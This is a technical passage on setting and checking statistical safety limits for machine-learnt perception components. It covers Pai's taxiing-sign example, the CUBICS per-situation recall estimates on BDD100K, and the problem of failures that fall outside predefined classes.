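SMIRK's limits came from earlier examples. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, calculates a limit from the risk that the whole system may pose. The example is an aircraft system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a No Entry sign, and the calculation goes like this:

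1. The safety assessment allows the system to overlook a sign in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.
2. A neural network examines 12 successive images of the sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. Seven misses are therefore a failure.
3. If the network misses the sign in each image independently with probability p, the probability of at least seven misses is the sum of C(12, i) pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.
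4. This sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 12.4%, so that is the highest acceptable generalisation error. Pai sets the limit for the test score at 10% to leave a margin.
5. To be 99.9% sure that the test score is within 1.2 points of the true error, half of that margin, the developer needs 26,393 independent cases.

This is clearly better than borrowing a number, because anyone can trace the 10% limit back to an accepted level of risk. But it is still a limit on an average, which can mask failures in particular operating conditions.

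Suppose the pilot faces a low sun in 5% of taxi operations, and the network misses the sign in half of the images from those operations. In the other 95% of operations, it misses the sign in about 7.9% of images. The average miss rate is 10%, which meets the limit. But in low sun, the probability of seven or more misses in 12 images is 39%. The system therefore overlooks about 2% of all signs, roughly 100 times the permitted rate.

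The calculation fails because low sun affects all 12 images of the same sign, whereas step 3 treats them as independent. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements, though not for checking whether a system meets them. He also argues that a system that meets all the requirements will meet the safety objective. In the example, meeting the per-image limit alone doesn't ensure that. Pai also requires the complete system to overlook fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, and testing this directly would reveal the problem. If the system missed no signs, passing that test would take about 15,000 independent encounters with signs, including the usual share in low sun. Applying the per-image limit separately in low sun would reveal the problem with far fewer cases, but only if the testers had identified low sun as a condition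 to test.

### Estimates for each situation with CUBICS

A developer can also keep collecting evidence after the system is on the road. The component runs in "shadow mode", making predictions without controlling the vehicle, and the developer records which predictions were right. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each situation, such as fog at dawn, instead of one running total.

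For a situation with r successes and s failures, their method estimates the success rate as

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

and gives the estimate an uncertainty of 2 / (r + s + 2). This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. Each new case moves the estimate towards the observed rate and lowers the uncertainty. If the vehicle can't be sure of the situation, one case can count towards several. For example, a miss when the chance of rain is 80% adds 0.8 of a miss to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

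Herd and colleagues tested the method on a current object detector, using 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes labelled by weather and time of day. The table gives some of the results for detecting people.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
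| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure is almost the same as the figure for clear days, and the 22 people in fog have practically no effect on it. The estimate for fog is very rough. An exact 95% interval for 5 out of 22 runs from about 8% to 45%, but even the top of that range is far below 65%. The interval treats the 22 people as independent, which is doubtful if several of them were in the same picture.

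Herd and colleagues class this situation as one where recall seems adequate but the evidence is limited, and they recommend either keeping the system out of such conditions or collecting more data. The advice is sound, but a recall of 25% doesn't seem adequate. A developer who reads only the uncertainty column might run more tests when the detector already needs fixing.

The added success and failure matter most in the rarest situations. The test images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The raw recall is 0%, but the method gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which reasonably shows that almost nothing is known. The 33% comes from the starting assumption rather than the evidence, so a safety case shouldn't use it without stating the uncertainty.

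Wrong labels can also make a dangerous situation look safe. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some of the clear-day results under fog at dawn, the estimate for fog rose. Even a small proportion of misfiled cases had a visible effect because there was little real fog data to outweigh them. The method never discards old results, so if the detector gets worse over time, years of good results can hide the decline.

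### Failures that don't follow the chosen classes

Separate limits, targeted samples and situation-by-situation records all start from a list of classes that people drew up, and a model's failures may not follow that list. Herd and colleagues accept this objection. Their example is misses that cluster among people in dark clothing at night, which a record for "night" would average with the results for everyone else out after dark. They also say that their overall estimate can't allow for situations that nobody has met or imagined.

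SMIRK's construction worker shows that luck can determine whether a test exposes a failure. The detector's misses of him appeared under "man" because he was the only man in the final test. The only man in the internal test wore business-casual clothes, and the second network raised the number of times he was missed only from 99 to 109, so being male was evidently not the problem. The worker's clothing may have been, but there was no class for clothing. If both men had been in the same test set, the miss rate for men would have been 2.0% instead of 3.8%, and the failure would have been easier to overlook.

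One response is to define the classes by where failures occur. Borg and colleagues describe earlier work on pedestrian detection in which a search algorithm varied the simulated scene to find dangerous situations, and a decision tree then identified the ranges of scene settings in which they occurred. They plan to try such searches on SMIRK. The method can find combinations that no engineer would have listed, but only among settings that the simulator can vary. Clustering images, as in the search for unlabelled groups of X-ray patients, doesn't require predefined settings, but the results need to be checked on fresh data.

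Another safeguard is to keep a plain random sample alongside the targeted ones. If a component passes 15,000 independent, randomly drawn cases without a failure, its overall failure rate is below 0.02% with 95% confidence. Any class of cases on which it always fails can then make up no more than 0.02% of all cases, even if nobody thought to test for it.
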